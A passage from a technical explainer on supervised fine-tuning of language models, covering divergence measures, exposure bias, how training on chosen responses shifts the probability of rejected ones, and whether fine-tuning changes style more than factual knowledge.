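Reverse KL is lower for the narrow model. The broad model writes the bad answer a tenth of the time, 100,000 times as often as the source does, which adds 1.15 nats to its reverse KL. The narrow model is penalised little for missing the second good answer, because it hardly ever writes that answer. Reverse KL is therefore called *seeking*, because it rewards a model for concentrating its probability in some region where the source has high probability.

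The reverse KL penalty depends on how rare an answer is in the source, not on whether it is harmful. If the source gave the bad answer one time in a hundred, the broad model's reverse KL would fall to 0.14, and the broad model would be ahead again. A harmless paraphrase that the source almost never writes would incur the same penalty as a dangerous answer of the same rarity. Computing reverse KL also requires the source's probability for whatever the model writes, which a set of references doesn't supply.

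Total variation agrees with forward KL in this example, but unlike either divergence, it limits how much likelier any category of response can be under the model than under the source. At a distance of 0.10, the limit is ten percentage points, however the category is defined. Total variation also tolerates outliers. If one reference in a hundred is corrupt and a model gives it no probability, the total variation distance is only 0.01, while the forward KL is infinite.

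Ji and colleagues favour total variation partly for that reason. In a toy experiment, they fitted a single bell curve to data with two humps. Forward KL produced a wide, flat curve that put a lot of probability in the gap between the humps, where there were no data, while total variation produced one that followed the larger hump. They conjecture that forward KL similarly leads language models to give too much probability to corrupted text. The analogy is limited, since a language model can represent many humps. Theis and colleagues point out that most such measures have the same optimum when the model can represent the source and the data are unlimited, so the choice between covering all the humps and seeking one matters only when one of these conditions fails.

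### How small token errors add up

A model generates a response one token at a time. Suppose that at every position, after a correct prefix, it gives 0.1 per cent of its probability to tokens that the source would never write there. The chance of generating 500 tokens without choosing one of these is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61 per cent, so about 39 per cent of 500-token responses contain at least one. For 2,000-token responses, the figure is about 86 per cent.

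The loss formula gives the same result. Each position adds 0.001 nats, for a total of 0.5 nats over the whole response, which corresponds to a misplaced share of 39 per cent. But training software that reports the average loss per token would show only 0.001 nats.

A response that leaves the reference distribution may still be fine, since the unexpected token could be a harmless synonym. Its quality depends on how the model continues, which cross-entropy training never evaluates because every prefix in the loss comes from a reference. For example, two models could assign the same probabilities after every reference prefix for the bleach question, and both could occasionally start with "Yes" by mistake. If one then writes "Yes, that is dangerous, so keep them apart" and the other writes "Yes, they clean better together", their losses on this example are still identical. Researchers call this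 mismatch between training prefixes and generated ones *exposure bias*.

Imitation learning, the study of how machines can copy an expert's actions, has a standard worst-case bound for the problem. Ross and Bagnell proved it in 2010, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

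Here $J(\pi)$ is the learner's expected total cost over $T$ steps and $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's. The bound assumes that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that $\epsilon$ is the learner's error rate (or an upper bound on it) in the situations that the *expert* encounters. Roughly, the probability that the learner makes a first mistake within $T$ steps is at most $T\epsilon$, and that mistake can add up to 1 to the cost of each of up to $T$ steps. With 500 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the learner's extra cost could be as high as 250, out of a possible 500.

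Some problems do behave this badly. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes has an exact formula. With the same 500 steps and 0.1 per cent error rate, the learner makes about 92 mistakes on average when it works from its own earlier outputs, compared with 0.5 when it is given the correct ones.

The bound is much smaller if mistakes are recoverable. If the expert could take over after any single mistake and limit the extra cost to $u$, the learner's extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, which for $u = 5$ is 2.5 instead of 250. But here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in situations that the *learner* encounters, which ordinary imitation doesn't control. In DAgger, Ross and colleagues' solution, the learner acts, the expert says what it would have done in each situation that came up, and the learner is trained on those answers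 too. On-policy distillation uses a similar idea with a teacher model as the expert.

### Whether the errors really compound

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reaches a more favourable conclusion about cross-entropy than earlier theory. It analyses the logarithmic loss over whole sequences instead of counting errors step by step, and proves that the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy doesn't have to grow with length. The result requires that the class of possible models include the expert and not be too complex, and that the total reward for a sequence stay within a fixed range, as it does when a grader marks a whole answer right or wrong. The quadratic growth returns if every step has its own reward and its own separate policy, but that case is less relevant to language models because they use the same parameters at every position. In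 small tests on text generation, the imitator's performance was largely independent of length, though the results were less clear than in the control tasks.

The condition that some model in the class matches the source exactly matters a great deal. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when it fails, for instance when a small model imitates a large one. They construct cases in which the class contains a good approximation but training with the logarithmic loss selects a different model, whose squared distance from the source grows in proportion to response length. They also prove that, in the worst case, no objective that adds up a loss for each token can avoid this growth.

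Experiments have given conflicting results on how serious the problem is. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia continue either real text or its own. If errors accumulated, the continuations of real text should have been better, and their advantage should have grown with prefix length. The ratio of quality scores for the two kinds of continuation stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 for prefixes of 20 to 60 words, with no upward trend. The model even wrote fairly good text after prefixes of shuffled words.

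Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found the opposite on a different task. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and asked them to keep a running sum as new words arrived. They then planted errors in the record of earlier turns. A turn counted as correct if the model updated the previous total properly, even if that total was wrong. Still, the more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This happened with larger models too, but not with models that reason at length before answering.

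The two findings are compatible. After a slip in an encyclopaedia article, many continuations are still acceptable, while a running sum has only one right continuation. He and colleagues' scores also mostly measured overlap with real phrases, so they could easily miss a false statement. Sinha and colleagues suggest that next-token training makes models continue error-prone text with more errors, which is plausible, but they tested finished models and didn't isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning. It seems clear that the 39 per cent figure describes departures from the references and isn't a sound estimate of failures. It assumes a constant error rate and no return after a departure, but real models violate both assumptions, sometimes for the better.

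### One reference per prompt

The discussion so far assumes that training can sample repeatedly from the source distribution. But a fine-tuning set usually has one reference for each prompt, which changes what the loss rewards on that prompt.

If only the first of the two equally good answers from the earlier example is in the data, the narrow model, which gives that answer probability 0.99, has a loss of 0.01. A perfect copy of the source has a loss of 0.69, and the broad model has a loss of 0.80. The narrow model now has by far the lowest loss, although it ranked last by forward KL from the true source. If the second answer had been the reference instead, the narrow model's loss would have been 4.61. Forward KL is the average loss over both answers minus the source's entropy, but a single reference gives the loss on only one of them.

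The optimum on the training prompts is therefore memorisation, where the model gives each reference a probability of one and every other response, including good alternatives, a probability of zero. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) make this their main criticism of cross-entropy in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. In their example, training on the reference "I like coffee" lowers the probability of "tea" for no good reason. They also object that the process has no stopping point, because training keeps pushing alternatives down as long as any of them has a probability above zero. They connect this to forgetting and to less varied outputs from fine-tuned models, and propose another loss, GEM, which they relate to reverse KL.

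In practice, early stopping and the model's inability to treat every prompt separately prevent memorisation. Across thousands of similar questions, some references will take the first approach and some the second. A model that hasn't memorised which answer goes with which question gets the lowest loss by giving both approaches substantial probability. The forward KL account then describes the average over similar prompts, but how closely it fits depends on which prompts the network treats as similar.

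The training loss doesn't determine how a model answers new prompts, so two models can both reproduce every reference perfectly and disagree completely about a question that isn't in the data. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study this case formally in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, with SFT as their main motivation. In their setting, each question may have a huge number of correct answers, the learner sees one, and it succeeds if it produces any correct answer to new questions. They argue that producing a correct answer is usually the real goal, and that copying the source's whole distribution is an unnecessarily hard way to reach it.

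Ways to choose among correct answers far outnumber standards of correctness. If each of 1,000 questions has ten correct answers, one standard is compatible with $1{,}023^{1000}$ different habits of answering, even counting only habits that choose evenly from a fixed subset of the correct answers to each question. Joshi and colleagues prove that maximising likelihood works well when the demonstrator's habits come from a small known class, but can fail to generalise when only the standard of correctness comes from such a class. They give a different learning method that succeeds in the second case.

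A model can have the highest possible likelihood on the references and still answer new questions wrongly. Suppose there are two possible standards for questions about cleaning products. One requires answers to warn of any danger, and the other accepts any fluent answer. All the references contain warnings, so they satisfy both standards. Two models memorise the references, but on new questions one warns users and the other writes any fluent text. Both have the highest possible likelihood, though the second may give wrong answers if warnings are required. A learner that knew the two candidate standards could avoid this risk by giving answers that satisfy both, but the likelihood doesn't favour doing so. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) finds that such overlaps between candidate standards determine what any learner can learn from demonstrations. It also compares demonstrations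 with two other kinds of feedback, the full set of correct answers and a checker's verdict on whether the learner's proposed answer is correct.

These results describe the worst case. A pretrained model doesn't answer new questions arbitrarily, and much of its behaviour on them comes from pretraining, but the reference responses alone don't guarantee that behaviour.

### Cutting off the tail when generating

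Some misplaced probability never affects what users see, because software can discard it at generation time. In *truncated sampling*, the software sets the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero at each step and scales up the rest to add up to one. One common version, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, for example 0.95.

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain why this helps. The loss on a token approaches infinity as the model's probability for it approaches zero, so a model that might meet unexpected text benefits from keeping a little probability on every token. They describe a language model as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one, and truncation as an attempt to remove the nearly uniform part. In a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens,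 a probability of one in 200 million for each unsuitable token adds up to the 0.1 per cent per position at which 39 per cent of responses went wrong, and almost any cutoff removes all of it.

They illustrate the damage with an older kind of model that predicts each word from the previous four. When they mixed a uniform distribution into its predictions, its text turned to nonsense as soon as it drew one word it would not normally choose, because it had no data on what follows such a word. He and colleagues' results with scrambled prefixes suggest that a neural network generalises better.

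Truncation also removes good tokens. GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald" at the start of a document, so top-p sampling at 0.95 removes every other continuation, including the surnames of other people called Donald. Hewitt and colleagues propose a cutoff that depends on how spread out the distribution is, and people judged the resulting long documents more plausible. But these cutoffs are based on token probabilities, not on whether a token leads to harm. If the broad model's three answers start with different tokens, top-p sampling removes the bad one at 0.90 but keeps it at 0.95. When an undesired token is likely enough to survive the cutoff, rescaling the remaining probabilities makes it slightly more likely.

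### From the optimum to a trained network

If forward KL is $k$ nats over whole responses, the share of the model's responses that leave the references can't exceed $1 - e^{-k}$. But developers measure the loss, which also includes the source's entropy, and they seldom know that entropy, so they usually can't infer from the loss how often the model leaves the references. A loss of 0.80 on a short answer could come from the broad model, whose source has two good answers and which puts 10 per cent of its probability on other answers. It could also come from a model that puts 55 per cent of its probability on other answers, if its source always gives the same answer. The bound also weakens as responses get longer. A forward KL of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens, which allows up to 99 per cent of responses to leave the references.

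The guarantees from learning theory don't fill this gap for networks of realistic size. Rohatgi and colleagues quote a bound on the squared distance between model and source that grows with the logarithm of the number of possible models and shrinks as the number of references increases. For a network with a billion 32-bit parameters trained on 100,000 references, the bound is about 440,000, though the squared distance can't exceed 2. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so it probably explores only a small part of the set of possible models, but the bound is calculated from the whole set.

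Even a precise loss value doesn't show how useful a model is. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that cross-entropy after pretraining can predict later performance poorly, and that *coverage*, the probability a model gives to high-quality responses, matters more. If a model gives a good response 5 per cent of the time, there is a more than 99 per cent chance that 100 samples will include at least one good response. That is enough for a method that picks the best of many samples, but a user who receives only one sample will get a bad response 95 per cent of the time.

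A response that the source never writes has zero probability at the loss's optimum, but the optimum doesn't determine where the leftover probability goes during training. A network that has learned to write one answer in a certain style may, temporarily or permanently, give more probability to other answers in that style, including wrong ones.

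## What happens to rejected responses during fine-tuning

Two studies tracked the probability of rejected responses while fine-tuning models only on the better, or chosen, response in each preference pair. In one, rejected responses became more likely throughout training. In the other, they became slightly more likely at first and then less likely.

### Two measurements

Hong and colleagues ran their experiment as a pilot before designing the penalty in ORPO. They fine-tuned OPT-350M on the chosen responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each training batch, they recorded the average log-probability per token of the chosen and the rejected responses. Both rose together over some 15,000 steps, from roughly −2.5 to −2.2 nats, or from a probability of 0.08 to 0.11 for a typical token. At times the rejected responses were more likely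 than the chosen ones.

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, tracked many more kinds of text. They fine-tuned four Pythia models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and two Qwen1.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. Each training set had 5,000 chosen responses from either HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, another preference dataset. Every 25 updates, or 100 examples, they took up to 14 kinds of response to each of 500 training prompts and averaged the log-probabilities of the whole responses.

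In one example, a user wants to get rid of a cigarette smell, the assistant asks what is going on, and the user asks what it means. The table shows some of the texts placed after this conversation and the average result for each kind of text.

| Kind of text | Example | Log-probability during SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | "You mentioned something about a cigarette smell, can you tell me what happened?" | Rises throughout |
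| Rejected response | An offer of more help if the user describes the situation | Rises slightly, then falls |
| ChatGPT's paraphrase of the reference | A request for more details about the odour | Rises slightly, then falls |
| Reference for another training prompt | A question about upcoming game releases | Rises throughout, but more slowly |
| Reference for a test prompt | A remark about not finding a good recipe | Rises slightly, then falls |
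| Unrelated English sentence | A purple cat dancing under the stars | Rises slightly, then falls, usually sooner |
| The reference's words in random order | "me about mentioned can smell, tell happened?" | Falls from the start |

The probability of the rejected responses eventually fell even though no penalty targeted them, which contradicts the claim that SFT has no mechanism for lowering it. The probability of good paraphrases of the reference rose and fell in the same way. The loss lowered both regardless of quality, as the analysis of a single token would suggest.

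Fine-tuning also made the model's answer from before fine-tuning less likely. Ren and Sutherland used that answer as a baseline and found that paraphrases of the reference lost probability more slowly than the baseline, while paraphrases of the rejected response lost it about as fast. When they trained a Pythia model on the rejected responses instead, the pattern reversed, and paraphrases of the rejected response lost probability more slowly. Fine-tuning therefore favoured texts close in wording or meaning to the training data, whether or not people had preferred the responses in that data.

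The overall pattern appeared on both datasets and in all five models for which Ren and Sutherland show SFT curves (they show none for the larger Qwen model). Ren's later thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, reports consistent trends in models of up to 3 billion parameters, but it draws on the same experiments, so it isn't an independent replication. It also describes the application to language models as preliminary. The SFT curves come from small models released by early 2024, and much larger or newer models may behave differently.

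### How training on one response changes another

Ren and Sutherland introduce their explanation with handwritten digits. Training a network to label one picture as a 4 makes it more likely to label similar pictures as 4s, including some pictures of 9s. Fine-tuning on one response similarly affects other responses, because the same parameters produce all of them.

Suppose one training step uses the prefix $u$, and we want to know what it does to the next-token probabilities after a different prefix $o$. For a small step of size $\eta$, the change is approximately

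$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid o) \approx -\eta \, A(o) \, K(o,u) \, G(u)$$

The factors apply from right to left:

1. $G(u)$ is the gradient of the loss for each logit at the training prefix. With the minus sign in front, it pushes the reference token up and all the other tokens down.
2. $K(o,u)$ converts that push into logit changes at the other prefix. It compares how the logits at the two prefixes depend on the network's parameters. If the same parameter changes would move both sets of logits, its entries are large. If a step at $u$ has no effect at $o$, they are zero.
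3. $A(o)$ is the softmax adjustment from the single-token analysis, which turns the logit changes at $o$ into changes in log-probability.

Every position in the reference contributes to the change for each token in a response. Adding up these contributions gives the change for that token, and adding up the changes for all the tokens gives the change for the whole response.

The bleach question shows how a bad response can gain from this. The reference starts with "No," and the harmful answer with "Yes,". Both first words follow the same prefix, so the earlier four-token calculation applies, and one step of size 1 lowers the probability of "Yes" from 0.200 to 0.163.

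The second tokens follow different prefixes, but both are commas. Suppose that after either word the model gives the comma a probability of 0.4, a full stop 0.4 and an exclamation mark 0.2. Suppose also that a step on the comma after "No" changes the logits after "Yes" by 0.6 times as much as it changes those after "No". The comma's probability after "Yes" then rises from 0.400 to 0.538. The opening "Yes," as a whole goes from 0.200 × 0.400 = 0.080 to 0.163 × 0.538 = 0.088, so it becomes more likely even though "Yes" becomes less likely. (This ignores any influence between the first position and the second.)

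At the third position, the reference continues with "the" and the harmful answer with "they". Training on "the" lowers the probability of "they" after "No,” and, to a lesser extent, after "Yes,". A rejected response therefore tends to gain probability at tokens where it matches the reference in a similar context and lose probability at tokens where it differs, so its overall probability can rise or fall.

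### What counts as similar

Training on one prefix can affect another even when the two are about different subjects. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) compares the feature vectors that models compute just before the output layer. For distinct samples, the average cosine similarity was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. The lowest similarity was 0.25 in Pythia but only 0.04 in Qwen.

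These similarities determine the part of $K$ that comes from the output layer. Tomihari proves that if no two feature vectors have a negative inner product, this part of a step raises the trained token's log-probability more than any other token's in every context. The proof is for reinforcement learning, but a step on a positively rewarded response pushes the logits in the same pattern as an SFT step on that response. The result may help explain why a sentence about a purple cat gains probability from training on dialogue. The sentence shares common words and punctuation with the references, and a step that makes those tokens more likely in one context makes them more likely in others.

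The rest of $K$ comes from the earlier layers and can distinguish contexts more finely. Even so, Ren and Sutherland found that similarity between texts in the models often depended on where the texts came from rather than what they meant. Training on one text by ChatGPT raised the probability of other texts by ChatGPT, including paraphrases of rejected responses and sentences with altered meanings. Their probability rose more than that of the original human-preferred response that ChatGPT had paraphrased. Ren and Sutherland suggest that a language model uses certain phrases so often that they help identify its text. If so, training on references written by another model would also make that model's typical mistakes more likely, as long as the mistakes were in the same style.

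Ren and Sutherland also suggest that SFT may affect format more than meaning, because paraphrases that kept the reference's format usually had higher probabilities than paraphrases that kept its meaning. This evidence is weaker because they told ChatGPT to use as many different words as possible in the meaning-preserving paraphrases. That can produce stilted text that a model gives low probability even before fine-tuning. A better test would compare how much the probability of each kind of paraphrase changed during training.

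### Where the downward push comes from

For whole responses, the requirement that probabilities sum to one is far too weak to explain the measured fall in other responses' probabilities, although Ren and Sutherland attribute the fall to it. In one of their SFT runs, the average log-probability of the references rose from about −130 to −90 nats over eight epochs (passes through the training set). A response at −90 nats has a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-40}$, so all the other responses together need to lose only that much probability to make room for it.

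The constraint has a much larger effect at individual positions. A reference token's probability can easily rise from 0.2 to 0.9, leaving the alternatives at that position to share 0.1 instead of 0.8. Training that makes certain words more likely after one prefix will also make them more likely after similar prefixes, which lowers the probability of any other words a response contains there.

Ren and Sutherland expected a very small $K$ between the shuffled responses and the references, because shuffled text doesn't resemble English. They argue that the upward pull is then almost absent, leaving only the downward push. But in their formula, $K$ multiplies both the pull and the push at another prefix, so if $K$ were zero, training on the reference would leave the shuffled text's probability unchanged.

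They give evidence for a better explanation in their appendix. Computing $K$ for a language model would take a great deal of compute, so they estimated a lower limit on its size from the observed changes in probability. They found that training on ordinary sentences sharply lowered the probability of shuffled text, especially late in training. This is probably because fine-tuning strengthens the model's predictions about which words follow which, and shuffled text contradicts those predictions at nearly every position.

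### Why the rise turns into a fall

The explanation of the turning point has the same kind of gap. As the reference becomes more likely, $G$ shrinks, and Ren and Sutherland say this weakens the upward pull on similar responses until the downward push dominates. But the downward push also comes from $G$. If $G$ shrank while its direction and the similarities stayed the same, both effects would weaken together, and the rejected response's likelihood would rise more slowly but never fall.

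The direction can reverse only if the mix of tokens that contribute to $G$ changes. One plausible account is that early steps mostly teach the model what the references have in common, such as the dialogue format, a helpful tone and frequent phrases. Rejected responses share these features, so their probability rises too. Once the model predicts the shared features well, most of the remaining loss comes from words specific to individual references. Training then makes those words more likely and the words that other responses use in their place less likely.

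In the bleach example, once the comma after "No" has a probability of 0.99, the loss barely pushes it higher, so the harmful answer gains little more from it. If "the" has a probability of only 0.2 at the next position, the loss still pushes "they" and the other alternatives down.

This account fits the finding that unrelated sentences usually started to lose probability before references for test prompts did. Ren and Sutherland note that the unrelated sentences were mostly descriptions, whereas the test references were conversational replies, like the training data. The replies had more in common with what the model was learning, so they gained probability for longer. Neither study tested the account directly by separating shared tokens from distinctive ones.

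The likelihood of reference responses to other training prompts never started to fall, because the model also trained on them directly. When the model trains on the question about game releases after its proper prompt, it also becomes more likely to write that question after the cigarette prompt. Ren and Sutherland connect this to hallucination. But the measurement can't show how often a model would start the wrong answer, because teacher forcing supplies each earlier word of the response. After a few words, the model may just be continuing a text it has partly memorised. Most of the gain in likelihood could come from these later words, while the misplaced opening stays as unlikely as before.

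### Why the two studies differ

Both studies found that the likelihood of rejected responses rises early in training. They differ on whether the rise lasts and whether the gap in likelihood between chosen and rejected responses widens.

Model size is unlikely to be the explanation, because OPT-350M is almost as large as the smallest Pythia model, and the Pythia models behaved alike across a sevenfold range of sizes. Repetition is a more plausible explanation. Ren and Sutherland trained for several epochs on 5,000 examples, so the model saw each measured reference many times. Hong and colleagues report one epoch for SFT, though they don't give a separate number for the pilot.

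If the pilot also ran for one epoch, both of its curves measured the probability of unseen text, despite their different labels. Every batch in a single pass is new, and the model computes the probability of a chosen response before training on it. The recorded value therefore reflects only what the model learned from earlier examples, as it does for a rejected response, so it is unsurprising that the two improved together. Ren and Sutherland, by contrast, measured references whose probability the loss was directly increasing.

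They also repeated their measurements with prompts and responses from the test set. Of the response types they compared, the difference between training and test prompts was largest for the reference. This supports the idea that much of the reference's lead comes from direct training rather than a general ability to recognise better answers.

The studies also averaged differently. For a single response, dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens can't turn a rise into a fall. For a group of responses, it can. Suppose a 10-token response gains 0.5 nats per token, while a 200-token response loses 0.1 nats per token:

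| Response | Change per token | Change for the whole response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | +0.5 | +5 |
| 200 tokens | −0.1 | −20 |
| Average of the two | +0.2 | −7.5 |

The average Hong and colleagues used would rise here, while the one Ren and Sutherland used would fall. Long responses dominate the whole-response average, and they contain more of the distinctive words whose probability training tends to lower.

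The effect on the rejected response also depends on how similar it is to the chosen one. If both start with the same ten tokens, training raises the probability of those tokens equally in both, because the prefixes and targets are identical. If the responses then differ by one word and continue alike, the later prefixes are nearly identical, so most of the training signal carries over to the rejected response. The probabilities of two responses that share only the prompt would separate much faster. The pilot used HH-RLHF and the later study used both HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, so the choice of dataset alone can't explain their disagreement, but the particular pairs in each sample could contribute to it.

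No experiment has tested these differences one at a time. The learning rate may be another difference, since it affects how quickly a model passes from the early rise to the later fall. The results are still compatible, because a short run over fresh examples would mostly show the early phase, in which the model learns the general form of the responses, and repeated training on a small set would show the later phase too.

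### Probability, the gap and what users see

Hong and colleagues were concerned with preference, so the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses mattered to them. This gap measures how much more likely the model is to write one response than the other, so it stays the same if both become ten times as likely.

When responses are sampled, how often users see a bad answer depends on its absolute probability, not on the gap between it and the reference answer. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of the reference answer to the bleach question from 0.1 to 0.4 and that of the harmful answer from 0.01 to 0.02. The reference answer goes from 10 times as likely as the harmful answer to 20 times as likely, so the gap widens, but users get the harmful answer twice as often.

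The total probability of all undesired responses is what matters, and the probability of a single fixed text is a poor guide to it. The rise in the pilot was about 0.3 nats per token. Over a 50-token response, that is 15 nats, which makes the response more than three million times as likely. Its probability would still have risen only from about $5 \times 10^{-55}$ to $2 \times 10^{-48}$, and no user would ever see that exact text.

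Undesired responses can't all become three million times as likely unless their total probability started below one in three million. A group that makes up 1 per cent of a model's output can grow at most a hundredfold. Large increases in the probability of particular responses therefore partly reflect a shift within the group. For example, the model may move probability from badly formatted bad answers to well-formatted ones without writing bad answers more often.

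In the calculation with "Yes,", for example, that opening became 10 per cent more likely, but the total probability of answers starting with "Yes" fell by 18 per cent. After "Yes", the comma became more likely and the full stop and exclamation mark less likely. A researcher who tracked one harmful answer starting with "Yes," could see its probability rise while harmful answers as a whole became rarer. Conversely, one rejected text can become less likely while the model learns to write many others like it.

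Neither set of curves resolves this, because both track the probabilities of fixed texts, not how often the models write undesired answers.

### When the rejected response is a good answer

A rise in the probability of rejected responses also need not be harmful. Ren and Sutherland call them "less preferred, but still reasonable". In the cigarette example, the rejected response includes an offer of more help if the user explains the situation, and the reference includes a question about what happened. Either is acceptable, so a model that gave both a high probability would serve the user well.

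HH-RLHF also includes pairs about harmlessness, in which the rejected response may give dangerous advice. Both studies averaged over all kinds of pairs, so harmless second-best answers and harmful ones counted equally. The curves could therefore hide a rise for one kind and a fall for the other.

Ren and Sutherland tested how much training on rejected responses harms a model. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen1.5-1.8B on 5,000 chosen responses from HH-RLHF for two epochs, and another copy on the chosen and rejected responses together. Because the second copy was trained directly on the rejected responses, their probability rose considerably. Both models then answered about 1,000 test questions, and two other language models judged which answer was better.

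The copy that had also trained on rejected responses won 47.3 per cent of the comparisons according to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 46.8 per cent according to Claude 3 Haiku. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so both results are only slightly worse than an even split. Directly rewarding the rejected responses had a small effect on judged quality, so the much weaker, indirect rise in their probability during ordinary SFT is unlikely to do serious damage on this dataset. However, the comparison excluded answers that had degenerated into repetition, and a small number of dangerous answers could easily go unnoticed in an overall preference score.

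## Effects on style and factual accuracy

SFT quickly and reliably changes the style of the responses a model generates, but its effect on their factual accuracy depends heavily on which facts the reference responses contain.

### Why style is easier to learn than facts

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 reference responses, and 900 of them open with a direct answer followed by three short paragraphs. One pass through the data pushes the model towards this format 900 times, but a particular fact, such as a chemist's year of birth, may appear only once.

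Facts of the same kind can also interfere with each other. Training on a reference that contains "born in 1931" raises the probability of 1931 and lowers that of other years. The next reference, about someone else, may raise the probability of 1954 and lower that of 1931. If the network doesn't separate the two people well, the effects on the probabilities of particular years partly cancel, but both references make the model more likely to write some year after "born in". A model can therefore learn what a factual answer looks like well before it learns the facts.

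The loss gives facts no extra weight to make up for this. If a model splits its probability evenly between the right year and a wrong one, the loss on that token is 0.69, the same as if it had split evenly between "big", the word in the reference, and "large". Stiennon and colleagues wrote in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that maximum likelihood, another name for minimising cross-entropy, has "no distinction between important errors", such as made-up facts, and unimportant ones. Their models, trained on human preferences, wrote better summaries than much larger models trained by supervised learning. That result supports their method but doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fixing this problem, because people's preferences reward many things besides accuracy.

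### Early experiments on surface form

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a small dataset should be enough for the later training. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, using the ordinary supervised loss and no reinforcement learning. The prompts were diverse, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant. This produced a competitive assistant, which shows that a few examples can have a large effect, but not that a larger dataset would teach only style.

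In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues examined models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's outputs. Human evaluators rated the models' answers highly because they were fluent, confident and well structured, but automatic tests showed that they were less factual than ChatGPT's. Models trained to imitate ChatGPT across a broad range of prompts got no better at Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and some got worse. In one example, a model's answer resembled ChatGPT's in style but was completely wrong.

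The teacher was more accurate than its imitators, so copying its mistakes can't explain that gap. The references showed the smaller models how a knowledgeable system answers but didn't supply most of the knowledge behind the answers. The loss rewarded the confident style whether or not a model had the knowledge to support it.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin et al., 2023) compares pretrained (base) models with versions tuned by SFT and often reinforcement learning from human feedback. At each position in the tuned model's answer, Lin and colleagues gave both models the same preceding text and compared their next-token probabilities. The two models ranked the same token first at most positions. They differed mainly on stylistic tokens, such as transitional words and safety disclaimers, and the differences mattered more near the start of an answer. *Nudging* (2024) similarly compares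 Llama-2-70b, Gemma-2-27b and OLMo-7b with their aligned versions, which disagreed with the base models more often where the base models were uncertain.

But counting positions can understate the effect of fine-tuning. Suppose a base model starts its answer to the bleach question with "Yes" and the fine-tuned model starts with "No". After "No", both models may predict the same warning about chlorine gas. In a 15-token answer, they would agree at 14 positions and differ only at the first, which could determine whether the user mixes the chemicals. These comparisons also can't show how much of the change came from SFT alone, because of the combined training.

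### Evidence that more than style changes

Researchers have since tried to separate stylistic changes from deeper ones. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) compares a base model, an aligned model, and the base model with only the "superficial knowledge" from alignment added (roughly, shallow changes in how it selects the next token). With this addition, the base model matched the aligned model on safety and toxicity but fell short on GSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning abilities may be less superficial than earlier token comparisons suggested.

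Part of the disagreement is about definitions. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), supporters of the hypothesis point to how few examples a model needs, how few parameters must change, or how much prompting can achieve without any training. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving through extensive fine-tuning. Both can be right, since 1,000 examples may bring most of the improvement and 100,000 may still bring more. The paper proposes a definition from algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a result.

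How much fine-tuning appears to change a model's internal representations also depends on how the change is measured. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that SFT mostly shifts stylistic tokens and preserves representations of meaning. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) compared the activations of Gemma 3 1B, the vectors it computes at each layer, before and after fine-tuning on four separate tasks. Their cosine similarity stayed at 0.96 or above, but two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.96 still differ by 28 per cent of that length.

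Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation into many features, of which only a few are active at once. After fine-tuning on a logical inference task, the feature vectors in a late layer had a similarity of only 0.557 to those of the original model. Some of the disrupted features seemed unrelated to the task. This suggests that SFT changes more than the raw activations show, but the evidence comes from one small model that had already been instruction-tuned. An autoencoder trained on the original model may also represent the fine-tuned one poorly, which would exaggerate the difference.

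Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, found a narrower effect in five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They measured *interactions*, which are groups of words in the prompt that jointly raise or lower the model's confidence in a response. Within roughly the first 1,000 training steps, SFT mainly removed interactions whose effects cancelled each other out. It seldom added reliable ones, and further training mostly added noise as the gap between training and test loss grew. However, they judged reliability partly by whether a different model had the same interaction, so they could have counted a newly learned fact as noise if the other model hadn't learned it.

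### Length, hedging and the teacher's phrasing

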